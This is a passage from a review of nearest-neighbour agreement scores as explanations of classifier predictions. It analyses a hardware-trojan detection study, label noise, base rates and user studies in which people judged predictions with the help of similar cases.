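The similarity of 0.9 also comes from the network's activations. The network might have matched the thickness of the pen stroke, while a person who saw the two pieces side by side would assume that they shared the open top. Twin systems can mislead people in the same way. One of Keane and Kenny's conditions for a twin system to succeed is that the user has enough expertise to relate the neighbours to the query. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025)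 cites research by Ford and Keane in which non-experts had difficulty with such explanations in less familiar subjects. It adds that the difficulty is most apparent when the prediction is wrong.

Roesel and colleagues' program lets pathologists open each retrieved slide at the patches that produced the match and judge for themselves whether the tissue is comparable.

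## What high and low agreement establish about correctness

Neighbours whose labels match a prediction support it only if a match would be less likely when the prediction is wrong. Whitten and colleagues' study of hardware trojans shows that a very high average agreement score can fail this test. A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which responds only to a rare combination of inputs, and a payload, which then leaks data or disrupts the chip. Software updates cannot remove a trojan from a finished chip, so engineers look for it in the design.

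### A high average alongside many errors

The researchers took 56,959 logic gates from 30 circuits and split them at random, using 60% for training, 20% for choosing a threshold and 20% for testing. The table shows XGBoost's predictions for the test set.

| | Predicted "trojan" | Predicted "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| 72 trojan gates | 50 | 22 |
| 11,320 benign gates | 54 | 11,266 |

Precision was 48.08%, so more than half of the alarms were false. Recall was 69.44%, so XGBoost missed nearly a third of the trojans. Its accuracy of 99.33% was slightly below the 99.37% that a program would have scored by labelling every gate benign.

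Average correspondence, the distance-weighted share of neighbours with the predicted label, was 96.51%. Whitten and colleagues read this as validation that the classifier "learns meaningful patterns in the feature space". But almost all the predictions and almost all the training gates are benign, so they would usually match even if the program picked neighbours at random. The paper gives no figure for random neighbours. The following calculation is not the researchers' own, but it uses their numbers:

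chance agreement = sum over all labels of (share of predictions with the label) × (share of training cases with the label).

XGBoost predicted "benign" for 11,288 of the 11,392 test gates, and 99.37% of the training gates were benign. Chance agreement is therefore

0.9909 × 0.9937 + 0.0091 × 0.0063 ≈ 0.985.

Random neighbours would average about 98.5%, two points higher than the neighbours the program chose. Distance weighting doesn't change this figure, because a random label is as likely to match at a short distance as at a long one.

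The real average is lower, at 96.51%, which is odd. Trojans must have had at least 2.6% of the weight among the neighbours, about four times their share of the training data. This may be because all five features are whole-number counts, so many gates probably have identical values. If the program always returns the same five gates for a common combination of values, and one of them is a trojan, that trojan counts against every benign gate with the same combination. Class weights would have a similar effect, though the paper's formula doesn't include them.

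The neighbours did carry information about trojans. Average correspondence for trojan gates was 75.28%. Random neighbours would have averaged only 31%, because they would almost always match the 22 "benign" predictions and almost never match the 50 "trojan" predictions. This better-than-random result hardly affects the overall average because trojans make up just 0.6% of the test set.

An engineer would most like to know whether low agreement could have revealed the 22 missed trojans, but the average agreement of 75.28% is not enough to tell. If agreement was 100% for all 50 trojans that XGBoost found, it averaged only 19% for the missed ones, and low agreement would have been an excellent warning. If agreement was 100% for the missed ones, it averaged 64% for the others, and the wrong predictions looked better supported than the right ones. Separate agreement figures for right and wrong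 predictions would settle the question, but Whitten and colleagues do not report them.

The documentation of Case-Explainer is more cautious: "Correspondence measures neighbor agreement, not prediction correctness."

The home page of Case-Explainer lists average correspondence of 99.9% for hardware trojans, 100% for credit-card fraud and 93.3% for breast cancer. The breast-cancer figure may be the most informative, even though it is the lowest. Fraud is usually rare, so a program that never predicted it could have almost perfect agreement. Breast-cancer datasets are more balanced. *Measuring the prediction difficulty of individual cases in a dataset* (Kwon, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses one in which 458 of the 699 tumours were benign. With that mixture, random neighbours would match accurate predictions only about 55% of the time.

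### How a rare class hides behind a high score

Suppose a tenth of the gates most similar to a query are trojans. Trojans make up 0.63% of the training data, so they are about 16 times as common around this query as overall. A prediction of "benign" would still have 90% agreement, which Case-Explainer would label "high".

The score isn't wrong, because nine out of ten similar gates are benign. But the engineer has to decide whether to inspect the gate, and that depends on costs as well as on the most likely label. If an inspection would reliably find a trojan, it is worthwhile when

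probability of a trojan > (cost of an inspection) / (cost of a missed trojan).

If missing a trojan costs 100 times as much as an inspection, engineers should inspect every gate with more than a 1% chance of being a trojan, including this one, which has a 10% chance.

A single cut-off therefore can't suit both labels. With a cut-off of 70%, a prediction of "benign" could pass without review even if 30% of similar gates were trojans. A prediction of "trojan" with 30% agreement would fall into the lowest band, although trojans would be 48 times as common among its neighbours as in the training data. Showing the base rate next to the agreement score would let the engineer see the difference.

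### Five neighbours are a small sample

With five equally weighted neighbours, the score can only be a multiple of 20%, so the 90% in this example could not occur. If 10% of the gates in a region are trojans, all five neighbours will be benign 59% of the time, and agreement will then be 100% even though there are trojans nearby.

The calculation treats the neighbours' labels as independent draws from the local cases. The table gives the chance of unanimous agreement for several local shares.

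| Share of local cases with the predicted label | Chance that all five neighbours have it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

If 70% of local cases share a label, all five neighbours will have that label 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A user who relied on unanimity in such a region would trust predictions that are wrong 30% of the time.

With five matches out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the local share runs from 48% to 100%. With fifty out of fifty, it would narrow to between 93% and 100%. Someone who considered every local share equally likely beforehand should estimate it at 6/7, or 86%, after seeing five matches out of five.

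Distance weighting reduces the effective sample size further. Statisticians calculate this size by squaring the total weight and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example of correspondence, with neighbours at distances 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the result is 2.6, so the score varies by chance about as much as an unweighted score from two or three neighbours.

*Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) notes that the neighbours' label shares approach the true local probabilities as data accumulate, provided that k also grows, but more slowly than the amount of data. If k stays at five, more data will bring the neighbours closer, but all five will still agree 17% of the time where the local probability of one label is 70%.

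Chance variation affects averages much less, because it mostly cancels out over thousands of queries. A study can therefore report average agreement to two decimal places even though the score for any one prediction is very imprecise.

### Wrong labels that match one another

More neighbours don't help if their labels are wrong in the same way, but they can help if the errors are random. Suppose a collection of pictures has ten classes, and someone replaced 60% of the labels with one of the other nine at random. Around a typical picture of a deer, about 40% of the neighbours have the label "deer" and about 7% have each of the wrong labels. With enough neighbours, "deer" is easily the most common label, although its agreement score is only 40%.

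Now suppose instead that the annotators mistook every deer without antlers for a horse. The neighbours of a new picture of such a deer will have the label "horse", and a classifier trained on these labels will probably predict "horse" too. Agreement will be close to 100%, so the wrong prediction will look certain. Random errors instead lower agreement, which makes correct predictions look doubtful.

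*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that the chance of a wrong label often depends on the case itself. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), the standard example is medical image diagnosis, where a poor or difficult image is more likely to be mislabelled. Similar images may well be difficult for the same reason, so mislabelled images can be neighbours. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) says that a majority vote among neighbours should correct most random errors, except in small clusters that are especially noisy.

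Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024), in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, measured how different kinds of error in the training labels affect a nearest-neighbour vote in which k varied from 11 to 51. They compared images using a network trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, so the wrong labels could not distort the distances. The table shows the vote's accuracy on a small sample of CIFAR-10, with 100 training images per class, and on a set of skin images with seven classes.

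| Errors in the training labels | CIFAR-10 sample | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 98.2% | 73.8% |
| 60%, at random | 95.8% | 65.9% |
| 30%, from one class to a particular other class | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| 40%, depending on the image | 95.6% | 62.8% |

On CIFAR-10, systematic errors in 30% of labels did slightly more damage than random errors in 60%. On the skin images, image-dependent errors in 40% of labels caused a drop of 11 percentage points, compared with 8 for random errors in 60%. Di Salvo and colleagues also plotted the CIFAR-10 images and found that systematically confused labels could cluster together, which makes them harder for a plain vote to correct.

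Ordinary human labelling mistakes can be much less harmful. Di Salvo and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 training set with labels from individual annotators. Although 17% to 18% of those labels were wrong, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to about 99%.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) found a similar contrast between random and systematic errors in labels produced by a language model. It estimates that random errors in 3.5% of labels would lower its classifier's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while the same rate of errors favouring an easily confused option would lower it by 1.3 points. The test labels came from the same source as the training labels and contained the same kind of error. An independent labeller disagreed with the test labels on 33 multiple-choice questions and picked the easily confused option on 18 of them, twice as often as chance would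 predict. But disputed labels accounted for only 11% of the classifier's apparent mistakes, and on the rest the two labellers agreed and the classifier was wrong.

Errors can be far more concentrated in real collections. Luccioni and Rolnick (2023), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked experts to check 13,450 pictures of wild animals in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. Overall, 12.3% had the wrong label. In the "crane" class, 22% of the pictures showed herons or egrets instead. In the "centipede" class, 60% were wrong, and most of these showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. Only 2 of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", a rare and mostly nocturnal species, were correct.

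Luccioni and Rolnick attribute many of the errors to inexperience. The pictures came from image searches that relied on the photographers' descriptions, and members of the public then labelled them, so either the photographer or the labeller could misidentify an animal. Luccioni and Rolnick also think that common animals are sometimes given the names of rarer ones that they resemble.

If the training pictures contain the same errors, a classifier given a picture of a more common kind of ferret could predict "black-footed ferret", and nearly all the neighbours could agree. A test using the existing labels would count the prediction as correct, so measuring agreement separately for right and wrong predictions would not reveal the problem. To find it, someone who knows ferrets would have to relabel a sample without seeing the original labels.

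Duplicates can make agreement a less reliable sign of correctness, since a copy of the query in the training data may have the same wrong label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) lists duplicates, wrong labels, and differences between the training and test pictures among ImageNet's problems. The Visual Recognition Group's *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K* describes a complete relabelling of the validation set as still in preparation.

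### When new cases come from somewhere else

Neighbours with correct labels can also agree on a wrong answer if the new cases differ from the training cases. The trojan study's main test split the gates at random, so gates from the same circuits appeared in both the training and the test data. Whitten and colleagues also ran harder tests that kept whole circuits out of the training data.

With one circuit held out at a time, the F1 score was 0.80 for the RS232 circuits, which are small variants of one communications design, and 0.06 for the larger and more varied ISCAS circuits. With each family of related circuits held out in turn, F1 fell to 0.033, compared with 0.568 in the main test. In this test, XGBoost found only 17 of the 358 trojans, and 97.5% of its alarms were false.

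This failure happens largely because the features' typical values depend on the size and structure of the whole circuit. The RS232 circuits have a few hundred gates each, while the ISCAS circuits have thousands. A trojan in an unfamiliar circuit may therefore have the same values as harmless gates in the training data. All its neighbours will then be benign, so the incorrect prediction of "benign" will have 100% agreement.

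Whitten and colleagues don't report correspondence for the held-out circuits, but the average could have stayed high. In one ISCAS circuit, XGBoost classified every gate as benign and so missed all 34 trojans, even though the training data included two other circuits from the same family. Random neighbours from the training data would have agreed with those predictions more than 99% of the time.

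Low average agreement on new circuits could have warned the engineers, but a high average would not have shown that the classifier still worked. They would need known labels for some gates from the new circuits to check that.

### Why agreement can be low

Research on instance hardness, the likelihood that a classifier will get a particular case wrong, helps to explain low agreement. One of its standard measures is k-disagreeing neighbours (kDN), the share of a case's k nearest neighbours whose labels differ from its own true label. An agreement score uses the predicted label instead. With two classes and equal weights,

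- agreement = 1 − kDN if the prediction is right;
- agreement = kDN if the prediction is wrong.

Low agreement can therefore mean that the prediction is wrong and most neighbours have the correct label, or that the prediction is right and most neighbours have a different label. A user who doesn't know the true label can't tell from the score which is the case.

Class overlap is a major reason cases are hard to classify. Kwon and colleagues compared 15 existing measures of difficulty with three of their own, partly on artificial data in which they controlled how much the classes overlapped. By their own measures, most of the difficult cases were in the overlapping areas and along the borders. Where classes overlap, low agreement correctly indicates that the features don't determine the class.

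Sometimes classes overlap because of how their labels are defined. ImageNet has separate classes for "meerkat" and "mongoose", although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. Experts working with Luccioni and Rolnick found that 11.9% of the wildlife classes overlapped with another class. A picture of a meerkat might therefore have neighbours with both labels, even if each label is defensible.

A rare class can have low agreement even if it doesn't overlap with any other class. If a class has only three training cases, at least two of a query's five neighbours must belong to other classes, so even a correct prediction of that class can't have more than 60% agreement. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) tries to allow for this by setting k to the square root of the number of training cases in the class. In the trojan data, this would mean 15 neighbours for a gate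 labelled "trojan" and 184 for one labelled "benign". The method is meant for finding wrong labels in training data, but a program could choose k from the predicted label in the same way.

A poor distance measure can also make an easy case look difficult. Kwon and colleagues found that kDN missed several easy cases in two datasets that mix numbers with categories, one about telephone customers and one about groups of shoppers. They attribute this to the difficulty of defining distance for such data. They turned each category into a separate yes-or-no column, so two customers with different payment methods differ on two columns and are about 1.41 (√2) apart on payment method alone. A difference of 1.41 standard deviations in monthly charges counts just as much, regardless of which feature is more relevant to whether a customer leaves.

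Low agreement may also mean that some labels are wrong. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) marks an app as suspect if most of its neighbours have the opposite label. Changing k, the number of neighbours, changed which apps were marked, but the total stayed about the same. A second check marks an app if a classifier predicts a different label from the recorded one. The classifier must not have been trained on that app, because classifiers tend to reproduce the labels they were trained on. Both checks can mark a correctly labelled app that is unusual, so someone still has to investigate the marked apps.

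### A model that is right where its neighbours mislead

The remaining cause of low agreement is that the model has learned something a count of neighbours misses. Suppose a straight line separates drinkers who are over the limit from those who are under it. A new drinker is just above the line, but four of the five nearest people in the files are just below it. A classifier that has learned the line will correctly predict "over", and only one neighbour in five will agree.

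Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, studied methods that can exploit this. Each method has a pool of 100 simple classifiers. For each query, most of the methods find the seven nearest labelled cases, check which classifiers get those cases right, and predict with the best of those classifiers instead of taking a vote among the neighbours. On 30 datasets, the best method averaged 83.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a vote among seven neighbours.

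The other methods' advantage over the plain vote came from the hard cases. When fewer than about 40% of the neighbours had a different label from the query's true one, the plain vote was the most accurate. When about five of the seven neighbours did, the plain vote was right only about 5% of the time, while the best of the other methods were right more than half the time.

The 5% is a poor measure of k-NN's quality, because the researchers had grouped the cases by how far their neighbours skewed the vote towards the wrong answer. In these cases, a correct prediction has only about 29% agreement (2/7), so a system that rejected every prediction with less than 70% agreement would reject many correct ones.

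How often low agreement means an error depends on how common such cases are. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with two possible labels and neighbours that split five to two. The majority label is correct for 800 of them and the minority label for 200, and the model correctly predicts 90% of the first group and 50% of the second.

| Model's prediction | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches five of the seven neighbours | 720 | 100 | 88% |
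| Matches two of the seven neighbours | 100 | 80 | 56% |

With these invented figures, low agreement is a useful warning, but predictions with low agreement are still right more often than wrong. Replacing them with the neighbours' majority label would correct 80 errors and introduce 100 new ones. Sending them to an expert, as CogCBR does with its least certain cases, would make more sense.

### What a study of agreement should report

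A study should break average agreement down by the true class and by whether the prediction was right, because users can't answer the questions that matter to them from a single overall average. With two classes, this gives four averages. In the trojan study, they would be for the following groups.

| Prediction | True label | Gates | Agreement with random neighbours | What high agreement would mean |
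|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | Trojan | 50 | 0.6% | Known trojans support a correct alarm |
| Trojan | Benign | 54 | 0.6% | Known trojans support a false alarm |
| Benign | Benign | 11,266 | 99.4% | Little, since almost any gates would agree |
| Benign | Trojan | 22 | 99.4% | The neighbours give no warning of a missed trojan |

Comparing the first two rows would show whether agreement could help engineers decide which alarms to investigate first, and comparing the last two would show whether it could help them find missed trojans. Both comparisons need an estimate of chance variation, especially for a group of only 22.

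Studies that measure how well agreement detects errors should also measure this separately for each predicted label, because the overall AUC can be high even when agreement adds no information beyond the label. Suppose every alarm in the trojan study had lower agreement than every "benign" prediction, but agreement was unrelated to correctness within each group. The AUC for telling right predictions from wrong ones would still be 0.85, because 52% of the alarms were wrong and only 0.2% of the "benign" predictions were.

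A shuffled baseline shows how much agreement to expect by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the training labels among the training cases, leaves the neighbours, distances and predictions unchanged, and recalculates the average. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times gives a range of chance results, which would centre on about 98.5% in the trojan study. Shuffling is better than the formula alone because it also shows how much the average can vary when the same few training cases keep appearing as neighbours. If the neighbours themselves vote on the prediction, the program must repeat the vote after each shuffle, because the winning label always has the most votes.

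Kwon and colleagues offer a more direct way to estimate whether a prediction is right. They train one model to make predictions, then train a second on new cases to predict when the first will be wrong. Unlike kDN, the second model doesn't need a new case's true label. Adding the agreement score to its inputs would show whether the score helps it predict errors better than the other features alone.

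All these figures should come from cases like those the classifier will face in use. For a chip designer with a new kind of circuit, the relevant tests are those on held-out families, where XGBoost missed 341 of the 358 trojans.

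## How people judge predictions when they see similar cases

An agreement score can be high for a missed trojan. An engineer who examined the neighbouring gates might still notice that something was wrong, or might feel reassured and stop inspecting. Few researchers have tested which happens. Dodge quotes a survey by Keane and Kenny, which found that fewer than five of 1,102 papers on post-hoc explanation by example included adequate tests with users.

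### What the studies measure

Existing studies measure whether people find an explanation convincing, whether they trust the system more after seeing it, or whether they get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Only an improvement on the last measure shows that precedents help, because people can also find a case persuasive when the prediction is wrong.

Even an improvement in people's overall accuracy can be misleading. In this invented example, precedents persuade a doctor to accept 95% of a program's correct predictions and 95% of its wrong ones.

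| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Doctor's accuracy if 80% of predictions are right | Doctor's accuracy if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without precedents | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| With precedents | 95% | 95% | 77% | 50% |

The doctor can no longer distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, yet accuracy rises from 74% to 77% when the program is usually right. Accepting every prediction would have scored 80%. When half the predictions are wrong, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy to 50%. Experiments often include many more errors than a real classifier would make, so that participants encounter enough of them. Their overall results therefore depend partly on the share of errors the researchers chose, and separate figures for right and wrong predictions are more useful.

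### Evidence that cases convince people

In 2003, Pádraig Cunningham and colleagues showed people predictions about whether drinkers were over the limit, with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) reports that people found the cases decisively more convincing than the rules. This is good evidence that people readily accept precedents, but it concerns only acceptance.

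Doyle, Cunningham and a colleague later tested precedents in three subjects, including whether to admit a child with bronchiolitis to hospital. Participants saw the program's recommendation, a past case, a text giving the points for and against, and a confidence value. They found the cases useful in all three subjects but preferred a fortiori cases only for bronchiolitis. Doyle and colleagues suggested that bronchiolitis is more complicated, so people can't tell as easily which outcome each difference favours. By contrast, most people already know that drinking more alcohol makes a person more likely to be over the limit.

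The same study also tried adding a nearest unlike neighbour. It had little effect overall, but people found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong.

### Ratings when half the predictions are wrong

Gates and colleagues tested several ways of presenting cases, using 85 records of people leaving a pub. Of the 110 people they recruited, 89 correctly completed all 12 trials. Most were young, and 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In each trial, the participant entered a drinker's details and received a prediction with one of four explanations:

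- the nearest neighbour alone;
- the nearest neighbour with a table of similarities and differences;
- the nearest neighbour with the same comparison in words;
- the most similar case over the limit and the most similar case under it.

Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the explanation was good for assessing the decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. About half the predictions were wrong, but nobody told the participants which.

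People gave the display with an unlike neighbour the lowest ratings. On average, they rated it about 0.4 points lower for goodness and convincingness, and 0.3 lower for trust, than the display with the nearest neighbour and a table. They also rated it lower than the nearest neighbour alone for convincingness and trust. Gates and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a contrasting case shows how far the nearest neighbour applies.

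They treat the lower ratings as a disadvantage, but the program was right on about half of these 12 cases, so people who trusted it less judged it more accurately. The average trust rating was above the midpoint for every display. The averages don't show whether the unlike neighbour reduced trust mainly in wrong predictions, which would make it the most useful of the four displays, or equally in all predictions, which would mean it only made people more cautious.

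Whether a prediction was wrong had a statistically significant effect on all three ratings. Gates and colleagues say the results suggest lower ratings for wrong predictions, but that they cannot state this definitively. The similarity of the nearest neighbour also affected convincingness and trust. Answering questions that led the program to the nearest case showed participants more of the search than entering all the details at once, but this made no significant difference.

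### Objections about fairness

Two studies found that people judged case-based explanations less fair than the alternatives. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues compared four written explanations of decisions such as loans and insurance prices. One described a similar past customer. The others gave statistics for groups of people, the influence of each feature, or the changes that would have altered the decision. Dodge reports that describing a similar customer lowered people's ratings of how appropriate the decision was and how fair the process was, most consistently in comparison with describing the changes that would have altered the decision. The effect appeared mainly when the same person saw several kinds of explanation, so people may find a precedent inadequate only when they can compare it with an alternative.

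Dodge, Liao and colleagues found the same ranking in a 2019 experiment on predictions of reoffending. Some participants objected that the matching cases did little to explain how the program reached its answer, which is the soundness objection in everyday terms. Others thought there were too few matches, or that too few of them supported the prediction. One complained that the program had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom a little over half had reoffended.

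That complaint is statistically sound. If 12 of the 22 had reoffended, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. A low fairness rating may therefore mean that the cases helped people see that the prediction was weakly supported. It is weak evidence of whether people were more likely to reject predictions that turned out to be wrong.

Van der Waa and colleagues included wrong advice in their study of insulin doses for people managing diabetes. Both examples and rules persuaded people to follow the system's advice even when it was incorrect. Neither improved performance compared with advice that had no explanation, though rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. These results are the clearest evidence that similar past cases can persuade people without helping them.

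### How examples change the way people see errors

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) reported a series of experiments in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*. Participants judged a neural network's right and wrong readings of handwritten digits, with or without the nearest training images found by a twin system. Seeing these images changed only how people perceived the errors.

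*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with 349 people. Participants who saw examples rated the network's misclassifications as more correct. Separately, people trusted the network less and considered it less reasonable once its error rate rose above 4%.

People who rate a wrong prediction as "more correct" after seeing similar examples may not have been fooled by them. They may find the mistake understandable and still recognise it as a mistake, as with the handwritten 6 that a network mistook for a 0. But if they can't interpret the images themselves, they can't recognise the mistake this way, and the examples could mislead them.

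Ford and Keane (2022) varied how much their 96 participants knew about the subject. Non-experts struggled with the examples, so the goal of the next study was to choose better ones for them.

### Typical examples instead of close ones

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* tested 98 English speakers on digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. After an introduction with sample digits, each participant judged 36 of a network's predictions, half of them wrong. Each query appeared beside three training images of the predicted digit. For one group, these were the nearest neighbours found by a twin system, and for the other, they were chosen by the new method, feature-guided neighbour selection.

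The new method builds a typical image of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel across that digit's training images. It then identifies the parts of the image that matter most to the network's predictions of that digit, and picks the three training images closest to the typical one in those parts. The ranking formula doesn't include the query, so the chosen images were further from the query than ordinary nearest neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92 on average) but closer to the typical digit (4.14 against 5.55).

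Errors are easier to see when the query is shown beside three typical images of the predicted digit, because the query looks out of place. When the network misreads a digit, the nearest images of the predicted digit are often unusual in the same ways as the query, so the prediction looks plausible.

| Average result | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of right predictions, out of 5 | 4.35 | 4.33 |
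| Rating of wrong predictions, out of 5 | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Predictions judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Predictions judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Time per prediction | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The judgements don't add up to 100%, probably because some ratings were neutral. People became more sceptical of wrong predictions but not of right ones, which is the third outcome and the one that matters. They were also faster. The gain was modest, though, and someone who accepted every prediction would have been right half the time.

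The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction, or how helpful they rated the examples, so a study that measured only these would have found no significant effect of the new method. Both groups rated the examples as less helpful for wrong predictions (3.1 to 3.3) than for right ones (4.3 to 4.4), even though people need the most help with wrong predictions.

All the images in both groups had the predicted label, so an agreement score would have been 100% for every query, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Participants spotted errors by looking at the images. This worked because anyone can compare two shapes, and the Kannada digits in the dataset are clean and centred. No group went without examples, so the study shows that typical examples are better than close ones, but not how much either helps.

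### Showing the classifier's record on the neighbours

People can also use neighbours to check whether the classifier got similar cases wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested a display of the two nearest neighbours with their true and AI-predicted labels. Half of the 26 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, from details like age, occupation and working hours. The other half guessed people's professions from short biographies.

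Each participant first made 16 decisions alone, then made them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was the two neighbours for eight decisions and a display of how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction for the other eight. The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases. The table combines Chen and colleagues' published counts for the two tasks.

| Help given | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
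|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 44% | 61% |
| Prediction and feature contributions | 88% | 21% | 63% |
| Prediction and two neighbours | 88% | 44% | 71% |

When the AI was right, people improved by the same amount whether they saw feature contributions or neighbours. When it was wrong, those who saw feature contributions did much worse than they had alone, while those who saw neighbours did as well as before.

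Most of the difference came from participants seeing the AI's mistakes on the neighbours. Participants saw neighbours in 78 decisions where the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both neighbours, and participants gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they gave the right answer only 14 times. The AI never got both neighbours wrong when it was right about the query, so two wrong neighbours were a reliable warning, but they appeared in fewer than a third of the errors.

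Chen and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud. Some noticed features in the neighbours that they had overlooked. One participant changed an answer from "psychologist" to "teacher" after recognising an organisation that also appeared in a neighbour's biography. Participants must have done more than copy the neighbours' labels, which would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions.

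The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. It had no condition in which people saw predictions without an explanation, so the neighbours may have added less than the table suggests. The researchers also deliberately included extra errors, so the AI was right on only 62.5% of the cases. People with neighbours scored 71% on these cases, but the AI was right 80.8% of the time on ordinary income data and 75.4% on ordinary biographies. If the AI had been that accurate in the study, and participants had responded to its right predictions and its wrong ones as they did, they would have scored about 81% and 76%, almost the same as the AI alone.

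*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same kind of display, showing two neighbours with their true labels and the AI's predictions for them, but simulates the participants with AI models. Such simulations could cheaply compare many displays before a trial with people. They can replace the trial only if the same things mislead both the models and people.

### Clinicians who search for similar images

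Trials with doctors mostly use content-based image retrieval, which searches an archive for images that look like the query image. The largest trial, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. The participants chose among seven diagnoses for pictures of pigmented skin, first alone and then with one form of help from a neural network.

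Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the network displayed a probability for each diagnosis, but did not improve when it displayed similar images with known diagnoses. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the probabilities, and opened fewer of the images as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the images took more work to use, because people had to infer the diagnosis from the resemblances. They add that a different form of retrieval might still help.

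When Tschandl and colleagues altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, the typical participant went from gaining 9.5 percentage points to losing 6.3, and even experts were misled. They did not repeat this test with similar images, which help less when the network is right but may also do less damage when it is wrong.

A more recent trial had favourable results. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, asked 36 radiologists to diagnose rare growths in and around the eye from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Twenty-eight of the radiologists had little or no experience of such growths. Each diagnosed eight patients, four with a retrieval tool and four without, and could consult Google and radiology reference sites throughout. An eye specialist who did not know which tools the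 radiologists had used judged whether each diagnosis would have led to the right treatment.

With the tool available, 73.6% of the diagnoses were correct, compared with 63.2% without it. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Average reading time was almost the same, at 257 and 260 seconds.

The paper gives more prominence to a larger difference in accuracy, between 70.6% when radiologists used only the retrieval tool and 55.9% when they used only other references. This comparison is biased towards the tool because it excludes readings in which radiologists looked nothing up. Without access to the tool, they looked nothing up in 43 of 144 readings, generally because they recognised the disease at once, and they were right in about 80% of these. With access, they looked nothing up in only 11 readings, so many easy cases probably counted in the tool's favour. The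 randomised comparison of 73.6% with access and 63.2% without avoids this problem.

Accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 patients and fell for 9. For three patients, two of the three radiologists working without the tool were right, but none of the three using it were. Rumberger and colleagues warn that doctors may misread retrieved cases as strong diagnostic evidence, although they did not test whether this caused the errors. With only three readings per patient with the tool and three without, some reversals would happen by chance.

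Evidence from lung scans is more limited. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, tested two trainee radiologists on CT scans of patients with scarred or inflamed lungs. They report in their summary that accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the two figures come from different sets of patients, and using the retrieval software was optional for the second set. When the trainees read scans of the same 14 patients six weeks apart, their correct readings rose from 10 to 13 out of 28. All of the gain came from one trainee, and neither change was statistically significant.

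Larger lung studies have mostly found improved accuracy, but their results on reading time are mixed. Rumberger and colleagues cite one study in which accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, one in which reading time fell by 31%, and one in which reading took 22% longer at first and 7% longer once the readers knew the software. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the gap*, state that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology, but Böttcher and colleagues used a Siemens application built into commercially available software. Doctors rarely use such systems in routine work, and the trials described here took place under test conditions.

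### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Van der Waa and colleagues compared advice with examples to the same advice without them and found no improvement. Chen and colleagues compared predictions with examples to no AI at all and found an improvement. Both results could hold for the same display if the prediction itself provided most of the benefit. Rumberger and colleagues used a stricter test than a comparison with no help, because their radiologists could always search elsewhere.

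The displays also differed in whether they could reveal an error. The twin systems show only cases with the predicted label, so people must notice for themselves when the query doesn't fit. Chen and colleagues' display could include cases that contradicted the AI's prediction. In the radiology trials, the tool offered cases with many different diagnoses and the doctor chose among them, so the cases weren't used to justify a single prediction. Chen and colleagues similarly note that earlier studies used different kinds of examples and different tasks. Wang and Yin found examples worse than feature contributions at helping people decide when to rely on an AI, while other researchers found that examples helped people detect errors.

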